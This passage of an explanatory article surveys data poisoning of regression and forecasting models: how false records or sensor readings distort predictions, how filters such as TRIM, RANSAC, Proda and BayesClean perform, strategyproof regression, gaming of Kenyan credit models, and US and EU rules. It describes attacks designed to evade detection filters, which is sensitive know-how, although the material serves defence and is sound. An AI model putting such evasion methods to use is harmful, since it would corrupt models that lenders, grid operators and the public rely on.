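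The attacker could instead change the real price by trading, which puts the false value into every feed at once. This costs money, and Gallagher and colleagues note that other investors may push the price back. Suppose that buying $100 million of a company's shares raises the price steadily by 2%, so the buyer pays an average of 1% above the old price. If the price falls back before the buyer can sell, the loss is about $1 million. To profit, the attacker would have to earn more than that from a mistake the false forecast causes someone else to make.

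In engineering, physical laws connect one reading to another. If 50 litres a minute flow into a tank and 45 flow out, the tank gains 5 litres a minute and its level rises accordingly. Someone who falsifies the inflow to read 60 must also falsify the outflow or the level, or the three readings will be inconsistent. Kortmann and Cramer had to delete the solar power that their calculated changes added at night, because anyone would have noticed it.

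Real sensors never agree perfectly, so a small enough change can look like normal disagreement. Imgrund and colleagues calculated that a statistical test would catch their manipulation of weather data about 3% of the time for wind and temperature, and 0.2% of the time for rain, if forecasters knew the normal error exactly.

Time is another obstacle for an attacker. Forecasters issue a new forecast every few hours, and genuine readings would correct the old one, so the attacker may have to keep falsifying data until someone acts on the result. Querying a secret weather model to learn how it works would also be slow. Imgrund and colleagues calculate that 1,000 queries, a low number for such attacks, would take about 500 days if the model ran every 12 hours. GenCast's weights are public, which removes that delay.

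Weather centres also blend observations from nearly a hundred satellites, and from balloons, aircraft and ground stations, with their previous forecast before running their models. If one satellite had a weight of 1% in that blend, a false reading 5 °C too high would raise the starting temperature by only 0.05 °C. Imgrund and colleagues allowed for this by keeping their changes tiny, but they altered the blended data directly. They did not show that someone controlling a single satellite could produce the precise worldwide pattern of changes that fooled GenCast.

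## Can false records be found and removed before training?

A model's owner can often find false records if they are few and lie far from the genuine ones. The usual approach is to fit the model, look for records far from its predictions, and remove them or reduce their influence. Published methods do much worse against false records that resemble genuine ones, and in some tests the model was less accurate with these methods than with no filter. The methods are also poor at separating a false record from a true but unusual one, such as electricity demand on the hottest day in ten years.

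### Methods built for accidents

Statisticians developed methods for handling bad data long before anyone studied poisoning. They designed these methods for accidental errors, such as a misplaced decimal point or a broken instrument, and two are still widely used.

Huber regression, which dates from 1964, limits the influence of large residuals. Like least squares, it squares residuals below a chosen threshold, but above the threshold the penalty grows linearly, so a record's influence on the fit stops increasing. In the six-record example, five true records lie on y = 2x and the false record is (5, 0). Least squares predicts 6.25 at x = 5, where the true value is 10. Huber regression with a threshold of 1 gives the line y = 0.4 + 1.8x, which predicts 9.4.

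RANSAC (random sample consensus) tries to avoid bad records altogether. Fischler and Bolles published it in 1981 for image analysis and map-making. It fits the model to a random sample of records and counts how many of the others lie far from the fit. If too many do, it draws another sample. A straight line needs only two records, so even if 20% of the data are false, 64% of two-record samples contain no false record.

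Both methods can fail when someone chooses the errors. Huber regression gives full weight to any false record whose residual stays below the threshold. It would miss the false helipad sale described earlier, which had so much leverage that its residual was zero. RANSAC can fail when a model has many inputs, because it relies on drawing a sample with no false records. A model with 275 inputs needs samples of at least 276 records, and if 20% of the data are false, the chance that such a sample has no false records is about 2 in 10²⁷.

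Jagielski and colleagues tested these methods against their own attack in 2018. On the house data, the attack multiplied the MSE of ridge regression by 60. RANSAC reduced the MSE to 4.7 times its value without the attack, but Huber regression more than tripled it compared with no defence. They also tried RONI, a method from spam filtering that rejects a record if including it makes the model noticeably worse. RONI did poorly because one false record among hundreds has little effect.

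### TRIM, step by step

Trimmed regression fits a model only to the records with the smallest residuals. TRIM, the version that Jagielski and colleagues designed for poisoned data, works like this once the user has said how many records to keep:

1. Fit the model to a starting set of that many records.
2. Calculate the residual of every record, including those outside the set.
3. Keep the records with the smallest residuals and refit the model to them.
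4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the error stops falling.

Choosing the records with smaller residuals and refitting the model can't raise the error on the kept records. There are a finite number of ways to choose the records, so the procedure must eventually stop. In the 2018 experiments it took a few dozen rounds at most.

The table shows TRIM on the six-record example, starting from the line fitted to all six records. The user has said that one record is false, so TRIM keeps five.

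| Record | Residual from the poisoned line | Residual after the refit |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | −1.25 | 0 |
| (2, 4) | 0 | 0 |
| (3, 6) | 1.25 | 0 |
| (4, 8) | 2.5 | 0 |
| (5, 10) | 3.75 | 0 |
| (5, 0), false | −6.25 | −10 |

The false record has the largest residual, so TRIM drops it and the refit gives y = 2x. The next round selects the same five records, so TRIM stops.

The result can depend on where TRIM starts. The published version starts from a random set of records, in this case five of the six. Five of the six possible starting sets lead to y = 2x. The sixth leaves out the true record at (5, 10), which gives the flat line y = 4. That line misses (5, 10) by 6 and the false record at (5, 0) by 4, so TRIM keeps the false record and stops. Running TRIM from several starting sets and choosing the result with the lowest MSE would avoid this, because the MSE on the kept records is 8 for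 the flat line and 0 for the right one.

### What TRIM guarantees

Jagielski and colleagues proved a limit on how much harm false records can do if TRIM finds the best possible combination of records and model. Let α be the number of false records divided by the number of genuine ones. Then there is a group containing at least a share 1 − α of the genuine records for which

MSE on the group ≤ clean training loss × 1/(1 − α)

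The clean training loss is the error of a model fitted to the genuine records alone, plus any penalty on its weights. At α = 0.2, the limit is 1.25 times that loss. Here α is the ratio of false records to genuine ones, while the poisoning rate is the percentage of all records that are false. With 20 false records and 100 genuine ones, α is 0.2 and the poisoning rate is 16.7%. At a poisoning rate of 20%, α is 0.25 and the limit is 1.33 times the clean loss.

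To prove this, suppose TRIM keeps 100 of those 120 records. It could keep the 100 genuine ones, so the best choice has a total squared error no larger than theirs. At most 20 of the kept records are false, so at least 80 are genuine, and the squared errors of those 80 add up to no more than the total for all 100 genuine records. Dividing by 80 instead of 100 makes their average at most 1.25 times the average for all 100. In the six-record example, α is also 0.2 and the clean loss is 0, so the best solution must fit at least four true records exactly, which the line y = 2x does and the line y = 4 doesn't.

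The guarantee has three limitations. TRIM may stop at a worse solution than the best one, as it does with y = 4, and no efficient method is sure to find the best. The user must also know the number of false records. At α = 0.2, the guarantee also does not cover a fifth of the genuine records. TRIM leaves out the genuine records that fit worst, which in a demand model might be all the public holidays. Jagielski and colleagues reason that a model with a low error on most genuine records should have a similar error on all of them, which would be true if TRIM left out genuine records at random.

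TRIM appeared to work very well in the 2018 results. Its MSE on the loan, house and warfarin data was at most 1% higher than the clean model's, and it took 0.02 seconds on the house data.

Weerasinghe and colleagues got much weaker results with TRIM in 2020 and found a reason in the published code. The code put the false records at the end of the table, and TRIM made its first fit to the rows at the top, so it started with a model fitted only to genuine records. After they shuffled the rows, TRIM still reduced the MSE on the house data by 38% or 70%, depending on the attack, compared with no defence. It changed the MSE on the loan data by less than 2%. On a third dataset, of risk scores for simulated radio transmitters, it raised the MSE by 7% or 32%.

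### Guessing how many records are false

An owner who suspects poisoning rarely knows how much of the data is poisoned. Müller and colleagues poisoned three datasets at a rate of 4% and ran TRIM with guesses of that rate from 0% to 10%. When the guess was below 4%, TRIM left false records in the data, and when it was above 4%, TRIM removed genuine ones. The model's error on new data rose in both cases.

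Their solution, iTrim, runs TRIM with increasing guesses at the number of false records and measures the error on the records kept each time. This error falls steeply while TRIM is still removing false records and then levels off. In the six-record example, the error is 10.4 if TRIM removes nothing, 0 if it removes one record and still 0 if it removes two, so iTrim would choose one. On the warfarin data with 2% false records, iTrim reduced the median error from 11.07 mg a week to 8.51, almost exactly what it was without the false records.

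This method works if removing the false records causes a sudden drop in error. The drop was large in these tests because the attack moved outcomes to the opposite end of their range. If the false records were no further from the regression line than many genuine ones, there would probably be no clear point at which to stop removing records.

### Gradients, neighbourhoods and small groups

Other filters look for signs of poisoning besides a large residual. *Sever* (2018) introduced a filter that examines each record's gradient, which shows how strongly the record pulls on the model's parameters and in which direction. In linear regression, a record's pull on a weight is proportional to its residual multiplied by its input. On the poisoned six-record line, the false record's pull on the slope is −6.25 × 5 = −31.25. Pulls cancel out on a least-squares line, so the five true records have a combined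 pull of +31.25, but the largest from any one of them is 18.75. The filter finds the direction in which the pulls are strongest overall, removes some of the records that contribute most to it, refits the model and repeats. The filter assumes that harmful records have large gradients that point the same way.

Weerasinghe and colleagues look at a record's neighbours instead. If records lie along a line, doubling the distance from one of them doubles the number of neighbours within that distance. On a flat surface, it quadruples the number. This rate of growth can therefore be used to estimate how many dimensions the data have around a record. Their measure, N-LID, divides the average estimate for the record's nearest neighbours by the estimate for the record itself. False records tend to have a high ratio because they don't fit the pattern around them.

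The method gives each record a weight between 1, for the lowest ratio in the data, and 0, for the highest, rather than deleting records outright. In the version that did best without any knowledge of the attack, a record whose ratio is halfway between these extremes gets a weight of only 0.13. The user doesn't have to guess the number of false records, but the method relies on them lying in unusual neighbourhoods.

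The next table compares four methods from the 2020 tests. It gives the change in MSE relative to ridge regression with no defence, averaged over poisoning rates from 0% to 20%, for the stronger of two attacks.

| Data | Inputs | Huber | RANSAC | TRIM | Neighbourhood measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices | 274 | +100% | +53% | −38% | −67% |
| Radio transmitters | 111 | +29% | +20% | +32% | 0% |
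| Loans | 88 | +22% | +33% | −2% | −12% |
| Stability of a simulated power grid | 12 | −7% | −6% | −7% | −3% |
| Computer performance | 6 | −36% | −70% | −86% | −76% |

Huber regression and RANSAC helped on the two datasets with few inputs but did harm on the three with many. The neighbourhood measure never did noticeable harm, but it was the least useful of the four on the power grid data, where there were only 12 inputs and genuine and false records had similar dimension estimates. The same researchers designed the measure and ran the comparison, so its good results need independent confirmation.

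Proda, by Wen and colleagues, resembles RANSAC. It draws many small random groups of records and fits a line to each. It then finds the records closest to each line, refits the model to them, and keeps the refitted model with the lowest MSE. Proda draws enough groups to make it almost certain that at least one contains no false records. The number of groups needed rises very quickly with their size. If 20% of the records are false and the acceptable risk of failure is 1 in 100,000, groups of six require 38 draws and groups of 50 require about 807,000. Wen and colleagues put the running time at 0.04 seconds for groups of six and 13 minutes for groups of 50.

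Each group must contain more records than the model has inputs, so Proda is impractical for models with many inputs. Wen and colleagues used only the first three to eight inputs of each dataset in the defence tests. With all 275 inputs of the house data, Proda would need more than 10²⁷ groups.

Proda also needs an upper limit on the poisoning rate. When the actual rate on the house data was 20% and the limit was set to 10%, the MSE was 0.075, compared with 0.10 for the undefended model and 0.03 for clean data. When the limit was set to 20%, the MSE was 0.005. Wen and colleagues measured that last figure on the records Proda had kept, so it is weaker evidence than it looks. Any filter that removes badly fitting records will lower the error on the rest, even if it removes the wrong ones.

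### False records that resemble true ones

All these filters rely on false records looking different in some way. In January 2026, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested an attack designed to avoid such differences. It balances the damage done by the false records against the risk that a defender will notice them, and the researchers could adjust it to favour more damage or less risk. Reducing the risk requires more false records, as in the earlier example of the thousand sensors. The attacker in these tests knows the training data but not which defence the owner uses.

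They used four datasets and poisoning rates from 0% to 45%, and averaged ten runs.

| Data | Training records | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Lending Club loans | 3,361 | 88 |
| Heart disease | 1,599 | 28 |
| Boston house prices | 253 | 13 |
| Household appliance energy | 9,868 | 16 |

Each defence's score is its gain, the percentage by which it reduces the model's mean squared error (MSE) on genuine test records. A defence that lowers the MSE from 0.10 to 0.08 has a gain of 20%, and one that raises it from 0.10 to 0.12 has a gain of −20%.

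Against the most cautious attack on linear models, most of the defences had a negative gain. Against the attack designed only to do damage, some helped when fewer than about 15% of the records were false but raised the error at higher rates. Huber regression did poorly on every dataset except appliance energy. TRIM, SEVER and Proda mostly did well at low poisoning rates and worse at high ones.

The six-record example shows why high poisoning rates are a problem. If copies of (5, 0) make up 30% of the data, the fitted line predicts about 4.4 at x = 5, which is 4.4 from the false records there and 5.6 from the true ones. A filter that removes the largest residuals therefore starts with the true records. The order reverses at a poisoning rate of 25%. In a synthetic example by Carnerero-Cano and colleagues, with scattered records around a sloping line, TRIM began to miss false records at a rate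 of about 24%, even though it was given the exact number to remove.

A filter can also make a model worse when no false record is extreme. Suppose genuine house prices follow a bell curve around the right valuation, with a standard deviation of £20,000. False sales make up 30% of the data, and each is £20,000 too high, but many genuine sales are further than that from the right valuation. Without a filter, the model's valuations are £6,000 too high on average. The false sales are then only £14,000 from the fitted line, closer than half of the genuine ones. TRIM, correctly set to remove 30% of the records, removes only genuine sales, most of them low-priced. This raises the line, which leaves more low-priced sales far from it, and TRIM removes those in the next round. The final valuations are about £14,500 too high, a gain of roughly −40%.

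The 2026 tests put some defences at an unnecessary disadvantage. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested poisoning rates of up to 45%, so they set the rival filters to reject 40% of the records at every rate. When only 5% of the records were false, such a filter had to delete at least 35 genuine records out of every 100 records. To save time, they also ran Proda with groups of five, though by the rule of Wen and colleagues the loan data would need groups of at least 89. The result for Proda is therefore little evidence of how well it works when set up properly. The failures at high poisoning rates are more convincing, since TRIM also failed in the synthetic example, where it was set to reject the right number of records.

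### BayesClean

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also designed a defence, BayesClean, that doesn't need to know how many records are false. It fits a Bayesian linear regression, which gives each prediction a range as well as a single figure. The width of the range comes from

predictive variance = noise in the data + uncertainty about the weights

BayesClean accepts records close to its prediction, flags those further away for inspection and rejects those beyond a second limit. In the experiments it also rejected the flagged records, so it removed everything more than half a standard deviation from the prediction. BayesClean estimates the noise from the training data, and false records that don't follow the genuine pattern increase that estimate. The range of accepted records therefore widens as poisoning increases.

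On the poisoned six-record line, the predictive standard deviation at x = 5 is about 4.6 if least squares supplies the estimates. The false record is 1.35 standard deviations from the prediction, and the true records (5, 10) and (4, 8) are 0.81 and 0.58 away. All three go. The remaining records lie exactly on y = 2x, so BayesClean recovers the right line, but it discards two true records to remove one false one. (This follows the paper's description of a band around the prediction. The formula in the paper compares absolute values and, taken literally, would accept the false record.)

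BayesClean was about as good as the other defences at low poisoning rates and better than most at rates above 20–30%, even against cautious attacks. In the synthetic example, it still removed the false records at a poisoning rate of 30%. DUTI, its main competitor, uses a small set of trusted records to find the training records that do the most harm. It also did well, except on the Boston house prices, where it had eight trusted records for a model with 13 inputs.

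If residuals follow a bell curve, only 38% of them lie within half a standard deviation of the prediction, so BayesClean's narrow band would discard about 62% of the records in a clean dataset. A lender with 100,000 ordinary loans would still have enough data, but someone with a few dozen records of engines that ran until they failed would not.

The band also helps little if its centre is in the wrong place. In the example with 30% false house sales, BayesClean would remove all the false sales and about two-thirds of the genuine ones, but the valuations would still be £5,600 too high, compared with £6,000 before cleaning. The false sales have already raised the line at the centre of the band, so the band keeps more of the high genuine prices than of the low ones.

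The attack in the tests also wasn't designed to beat BayesClean, and an attacker who knew about it might do more damage. BayesClean and the other defences had some negative gains when the model was a neural network.

### A false reading or a real heat wave?

If the false record in the six-record example were (5, 20) instead of (5, 0), TRIM would drop it for the same reason and again return y = 2x with no error on the remaining records. But if x measures heat and y measures electricity demand, (5, 20) could be a genuine reading from the first severe heat wave in the data, when every air conditioner was running. TRIM would still delete it, because a true reading and a false one with the same values have the same residual. The resulting model would then predict a demand of 10 for the next such day.

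Published tests provide little evidence about this problem. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues split their data at random so that the training and test records came from the same conditions. They chose this because, with a split by date, they couldn't have told whether errors came from the attack or from real changes over time. That makes sense for measuring an attack, but an owner has to deal with attacks and real changes at the same time.

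Weerasinghe and colleagues checked whether their defences did harm when there was no attack, and the defences made almost no difference. They suggested that the datasets contained so many similar records that losing some didn't matter. This is reassuring for typical cases but not for rare ones such as heat waves, because errors on a few days hardly change the average, as with the public holidays in the earlier demand example.

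Deleting a true extreme can do much more harm than keeping a false one. In the earlier grid example, a missing megawatt cost ten times as much as a surplus one. Suppose deleting genuine heat-wave readings would make the forecast for the next heat wave too low by as much as keeping false ones would make it too high. Leaving aside any safety margin, the operator should then delete the readings only if the chance that they are genuine is below about 9%. A filter that removes the most unusual 10% of records does so regardless of these costs.

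A filter can also delete real market shocks as errors. The simplest volatility forecast is the square root of the average squared return. If 990 of 1,000 daily returns have a standard deviation of 1% and the other ten are crash-day losses of 8%, the forecast is 1.28%. If a filter deletes the crash days, the forecast falls to 1%. Under the £233,000 loss limit described earlier, the trader's largest allowed position would then grow from £7.8 million to £10 million, and another 8% fall would cost £800,000 instead of about £627,000. A trader whose bonus depends on the size of the position has a reason to say that the crash days were bad data.

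Telling fraud from real change usually requires information from outside the training data, such as an independent instrument or a record of who supplied each reading. A real heat wave raises temperatures at every station in the region and demand from unrelated customers, and a market crash shows up in every supplier's prices. If the odd readings all come from one contributor, fraud or a fault is more likely.

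With BayesClean's settings, someone would have to inspect about 4,800 records in a clean dataset of 10,000 with bell-shaped residuals. One way to shorten the list is to fit the model with and without the suspicious records and look first at the cases where the choice affects a decision. Least squares predicts 13.75 at x = 5 with (5, 20) included and 10 without it. At x = 2 both lines predict 4, so a forecast for a mild day doesn't depend on whether the reading was real.

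## What protects a model besides filtering its data?

A filter checks for false records after people submit them. A model's owner can also choose a fitting method that gives people less reason to lie.

*Strategyproof Linear Regression in High Dimensions* (2018), by Chen, Podimata and colleagues, gives an example of why people might lie about the data they supply. The fashion chain Zara predicted demand at each shop partly from the quantities that shop managers requested. Because popular items were scarce, many managers distorted their requests.

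Suppose five similar shops could sell 10, 12, 14, 18 and 26 coats, and head office sends every shop the same number. Each manager wants that number to be as close as possible to what their own shop can sell. The table shows what happens if head office uses the mean or the median of the numbers the managers report.

| Reports | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| All five honest | 16 | 14 |
| Fifth manager reports 76 instead of 26 | 26 | 14 |
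| Fourth manager reports 28 instead of 18 | 18 | 14 |
| Fourth manager reports 11 instead of 18 | 14.6 | 12 |

With the mean, the fourth and fifth managers can each get exactly the number they want by exaggerating. With the median, exaggerating does nothing, because their honest reports are already above it. They can move the median only by reporting less than 14, which lowers it further from what they want. Similarly, the managers below the median can only raise it, and the median is already the number the third manager wants.

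This protection depends on what people want. If the first manager wants as many coats as possible, reporting 100 instead of 10 helps by raising the median from 14 to 18. A homeowner who wants the highest possible valuation has the same incentive to exaggerate. The median still limits the damage, because one false report can move it only as far as the next honest report but can move the mean by any amount.

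### From a median to a regression line

Least squares with no inputs gives the mean. A method called least absolute deviations gives the median instead. It picks the model that minimises

sum of |recorded outcome − prediction|

and it also works with inputs. Dekel, Fischer and Procaccia (2010), in *Incentive compatible regression learning*, proved that people have no reason to lie to this method under certain conditions:

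- Everyone knows the inputs, and people can misreport only the outcomes.
- Each person supplies one record and wants the prediction for that record to be as close as possible to its true outcome.
- The average of any two permitted models is also a permitted model, which is true of straight lines.
- If several models fit equally well, a suitable rule fixed in advance decides between them.

Under these conditions, nobody can improve their own prediction by lying, whatever the others report. A group can't gain by lying either, unless at least one member ends up worse off. Chen and colleagues showed that this still holds if the owner weights records based on their inputs, or adds a penalty like those in ridge regression and LASSO. But it doesn't hold for every similar method, and they give an example in which someone gains by lying to a quantile regression that predicts the 40th percentile.

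A company could also remove any reason to lie by ignoring the reports and always sending 15 coats. It is harder to get truthful reports without losing much accuracy. In the coat example, using the median instead of the mean loses little, raising the MSE from 32 to 36. But Chen and colleagues proved that any method that makes lying pointless must have at least twice the MSE of least squares on some data.

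Huang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Efficiency Guarantees for Strategyproof Linear Regression*, found that the best strategyproof method has, in the worst case, exactly d + 1 times the MSE of least squares, where d is the number of coefficients, including the constant. Their method multiplies each absolute residual by the square root of the record's leverage. For a straight line with one input, d is 2, so the MSE can triple and the typical error can rise by about 70%. For a house-price model with 275 inputs, the limit is 277 times, which is too high to be reassuring.

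Most data should give much better results than this worst case. The proof that no method can do better uses a dataset with only one more record than the model has coefficients. In large datasets with normally distributed errors, ordinary least absolute deviations needs about 57% more records than least squares to be equally precise.

A lottery can lower the worst case. For the coats, head office could toss a coin and send the mean on heads or the number in a randomly chosen report on tails. A manager above the mean who exaggerates by 10 raises the mean by 2, which is an average gain of 1 because the mean is used half the time. But there is a one-in-ten chance that head office picks that manager's report and sends 10 coats too many, which is an average loss of 1. The manager therefore gains nothing by exaggerating, and the expected MSE is 48, or 1.5 times that of the mean. Huang and colleagues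 extended this idea to regression and kept the ratio below 2 for any number of inputs. The lottery no longer helps if people care about the square of their error, and few homeowners would accept a valuation that depended on a coin toss.

Some evidence suggests that people respond to these incentives. Huang and colleagues cite a 2015 laboratory study in which participants misreported more often under least squares than under a method that made lying pointless.

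None of this stops a saboteur, who doesn't care about the prediction for their own record. In the six-record example, where the true records lie on y = 2x, least absolute deviations still returns the right line when the false record is at (5, 0). When the false record is at (20, 0), the total absolute error is 40 for the true line but about 14 for a nearly flat line through the false record, so the method no longer returns the true line. The weights proposed by Huang and colleagues would make this worse, because they give high-leverage records more influence.

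The conditions also exclude the paper mills, which each supplied all the readings for their own baseline, and a developer who reports the prices of twenty flats. The method suits contributors like Zara's managers, who each have one number to report and want a prediction that fits it.

### Paying people to game a model in Kenya

Lenders often have the opposite problem, because borrowers control the inputs. In Kenya, 27% of adults had a "digital credit" loan at the time of the field experiment in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025). Digital lenders decide whom to lend to by looking at how applicants use their phones, and some borrowers learn which behavior the lender rewards. The paper cites a Bloomberg report about a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to study one lender's decisions for months, then took $30,000 in a day.

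Their method estimates how people will respond to a model before anyone uses it. Suppose a model pays w for each extra phone call, and changing the number of calls by s costs a person ½·c·s² in money and trouble. The person does best by making w/c extra calls. An ordinary model assumes that people will go on behaving as they did in the training data. The "strategy-robust" model instead picks the constant a and the weight w that minimise the average of

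(right payment − a − w × (usual calls + w/c))²

If everyone had the same cost c, everyone would make the same number of extra calls, and adjusting the regression's constant term could correct for them. Predictions get worse mainly because some people can change their behaviour more easily than others, so someone may make many calls only because they are good at gaming the model.

The researchers recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi and installed an app that recorded over 1,000 features of phone use, such as when people called or texted. In some weeks the app paid participants for one behaviour, for example 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call, while in other weeks they had no incentive to change their habits. The researchers used this to measure how hard each behaviour was to change. Payment affected the number of texts people sent 49 times as strongly as the number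 of people they called during working hours.

In the final stage, the app offered people up to 1,000 shillings if their phone use made them look like, for example, high earners. The researchers randomly assigned participants to a standard LASSO model or a robust one, each with at most three inputs. They told some participants only what the model was predicting, and showed others the formula and a calculator to work out their pay.

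The standard income model deducted 0.395 cents for each text sent, and the robust model deducted 0.107 cents. Given the estimated cost of changing this habit, an average participant would send about 11 fewer texts a week under the standard model and 3 fewer under the robust one. The next table gives the typical error in dollars of weekly payment.

| | All predictions, standard | All predictions, robust | Income only, standard | Income only, robust |
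|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula secret | 3.78 | 3.71 | 3.55 | 3.53 |
| Formula disclosed | 4.64 | 4.13 | 3.68 | 3.48 |

Disclosing the formula raised the standard model's error by 23%. The robust model's error after disclosure was 9.3% higher than the standard model's error when its formula was secret. Across all the predictions together, the robust model's advantage under disclosure is unlikely to be due to chance, but for income alone it could easily be.

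This is good evidence that a model can account for gaming by real people, but weaker evidence of how well a lender would do. Phone use explained under 3% of the variation in income, so the models were inaccurate even before anyone gamed them. Participants had only a week to respond to each challenge, while a borrower can experiment for months. Financial regulations also prevented the researchers from making actual loans.

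The main cost is measuring how easily people can change each behaviour, which took weeks of paid trials. Asking people to guess is cheaper but may not be reliable. In the 2025 paper, the guesses of 171 people had a correlation of only 0.30 with the trial measurements. An earlier version, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), reported a correlation of 0.75 from a similar survey.

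Companies more commonly keep the formula secret and refit the model once people have learned to game it. Björkegren and colleagues simulated a case in which refitting lowered the weight on an easily changed behaviour, people stopped manipulating it, and the next refit raised the weight again. The refitted model's squared error swung between about 4,200 and 1,490 in the first few rounds, compared with 6.9 for the robust model, and the cycle was still going after 1,000 refits. They chose this example to show how badly refitting can go. In simulations based on the Kenyan data, about four refits brought the standard model close to the robust one, but further refits made it worse.

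### Controls on instruments, data and staff

A robust formula does not help if someone heats a thermometer or edits a stored weight. Owners need more ordinary controls against such tampering, and the evidence for those controls comes more from individual cases than from experiments.

An independent instrument protects against tampering at the point of measurement, especially if it is a different make and someone else maintains it. Suppose a plant's thousand identical sensors all read 0.5 °C too high, and the owner installs reference thermometers beside ten of them. If each pair normally disagrees by about 0.5 °C in either direction, chance typically moves the average disagreement over ten pairs by 0.16 °C. A shift of 0.5 °C is three times that, so the owner would probably notice it. The owner has to buy and calibrate the thermometers. Someone also has to treat a disagreement as possible fraud,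 which the weather staff in Colorado didn't do.

If a model's owner records where each reading or sale came from, they can remove everything from a source once one of its records is found to be false, although this doesn't prevent false submissions. The owner can also refit the model without each contributor in turn and see whose absence changes the predictions most. For the warfarin data, with its 59 contributors, that means 59 quick refits. An unusual hospital with honest records may also stand out, so a large change is only a reason to investigate. Record-keeping takes storage and staff time, and contributors may object to being identifiable. Without it, tampering can go untraced, as it did when App Annie's engineers altered estimates by hand.

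A small trusted dataset consists of records that the owner has collected or checked independently. Filters such as DUTI use one to find harmful records, and it also closes a gap in tests like Cook County's, where false sales could enter both the training data and the test data. The size it needs depends on the bias the owner wants to detect. If a valuation model's individual errors are typically 10%, the number of independently valued homes needed to make a bias of b% stand out at three times the effect of chance is

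(3 × 10 / b)²

That is 36 homes for a bias of 5% and 900 for a bias of 1%. At £400 per inspection, this costs £14,400 or £360,000. A random sample of either size would probably miss a fraud that affected only twenty flats in a large city, so when a lender is about to lend an unusual amount to one developer's buyers, it should also inspect some of those homes.

Delaying new records gives staff time to find false ones before the model learns from them. If staff have the same chance of finding a false record each day, and take 14 days on average, they will find nearly nine in ten during a 30-day delay. But the delay also makes the model out of date. When house prices are rising by 20% a year, as they were in the United States in 2021, a month's delay makes valuations about 1.5% too low, or £3,000 on a £200,000 house. A grid operator could delay the data it uses to refit its model but not the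 latest readings, which it needs for tomorrow's forecast. No reasonable delay would have been long enough to catch Exelon's spreadsheet error, which lasted 20 months.

Restricting who can change parameters protects the fitted model itself. One person proposes a change, and a second person who understands the model approves it. The owner can also store a digital fingerprint of the approved parameters, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single weight, and check the parameters against it before each run. Two Sigma's written requests were a weak control because nobody reviewed their substance. A real review takes a second expert's time and slows urgent repairs, and it doesn't stop false training data from corrupting an approved refit.

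Comparing each new model with the previous one can reveal such a refit. The owner gives both models the same inputs and looks for groups of cases where their predictions differ. In the earlier example of false public holidays in an electricity demand model, the MSE hardly changed, but comparing the two models' holiday forecasts would show the full 83 MW drop. Two genuine new holidays would typically have moved the forecast by only 19 MW.

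A patient manipulator could still shift the model a little at each refit. If each version values a street 1% higher than the one before, twelve monthly refits raise the valuation by nearly 13%. The owner therefore also needs to compare the new model with one from a year ago and work out how much of the difference comes from real changes in the market.

### What US law requires

Mortgage lenders are under the most specific duty. Six US agencies, including the Federal Reserve and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, issued a rule in 2024 called *Quality Control Standards for Automated Valuation Models*, and it took effect on 1 October 2025. It applies when a lender uses such a model to decide on a mortgage secured by the borrower's main home, and to firms that use one when they package these mortgages into securities. They must have policies and controls designed to:

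- ensure a high level of confidence in the estimates
- protect against the manipulation of data
- seek to avoid conflicts of interest
- require random sample testing and reviews
- comply with laws against discrimination

The rule lets lenders choose how to protect against manipulation. It sets no maximum error and doesn't require a trusted dataset or any particular filter. This lets a small lender do less than a large one and allows methods to improve, but two lenders could comply with very different levels of protection. A lender that buys its valuations from an outside company may be unable to see the training data, but it is still responsible for having controls. The rule doesn't cover models used only to monitor existing loans.

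US energy law targets the manipulator instead of the model's owner. In 2005 Congress banned manipulation in wholesale electricity and natural gas markets and set penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, a limit that has since risen with inflation. The regulator, FERC, applies the ban to fraud and to false or misleading statements in connection with a sale, and used it against the two paper mills. FERC must show that the person acted intentionally or recklessly. A separate rule requires certain electricity sellers to give grid operators accurate information, and a seller that fails to take proper care can break it without intending to deceive anyone.

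These laws give a model limited protection because they apply after manipulation has happened and don't require a grid operator to make its forecasts hard to manipulate. FERC also has little authority over the main Texas grid, where the state has its own rules. Another federal law makes it a crime to knowingly give false reports that could affect commodity prices, which would cover a trader who lied about how much gas was in storage.

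On 17 April 2026 the three main federal banking regulators replaced the guidance on model risk they had followed since 2011 with a less demanding version. They expect the new guidance to be most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets (Federal Reserve, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, 2026). The old guidance applied to banks of every size, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*. The new guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents but covers other AI models, so it still covers a bank's regression models for credit losses. It keeps the main elements of the old approach, such as independent validation, monitoring and a list of the models in use.

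The guidance is not binding, however. Reg Report's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) quotes the FDIC, one of the regulators, as saying that "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism". Supervisors can still criticise a bank if poor control of its models leads to unsafe practices or breaks another law, according to KPMG (2026). Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists older documents that the regulators also withdrew, including a 1997 guide to examining credit-scoring models. KPMG says the regulators plan to ask for public comments on AI models, so more guidance may follow.

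### The EU's AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act is the only one of these rules that mentions poisoning. It requires "high-risk" AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure. Where appropriate, the developer must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on the training data or pretrained components, and inputs designed to cause a mistake. Like the US valuation rule, it doesn't specify which methods to use.

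Article 15 doesn't yet apply to these systems. Developers were due to comply from 2 August 2026, but a regulation that came into force on 27 July postponed the date, according to the law firm Cooley. The trade association Leaseurope gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. Pub Affairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* says the delay is meant to give time for the technical standards that developers will need to comply.

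The stand-alone category includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. It also includes safety components in the supply of electricity, gas and water. A system that shuts down equipment to prevent an explosion would count as a safety component, but an ordinary forecast of tomorrow's electricity demand probably wouldn't.

It is also uncertain how far the Act covers the simplest regression models. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines place some uses of linear and logistic regression outside the Act's definition of AI. A bank might argue that a basic credit scorecard is exempt, even though false data could distort its results just as they could a neural network's.

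### Where the rules stop

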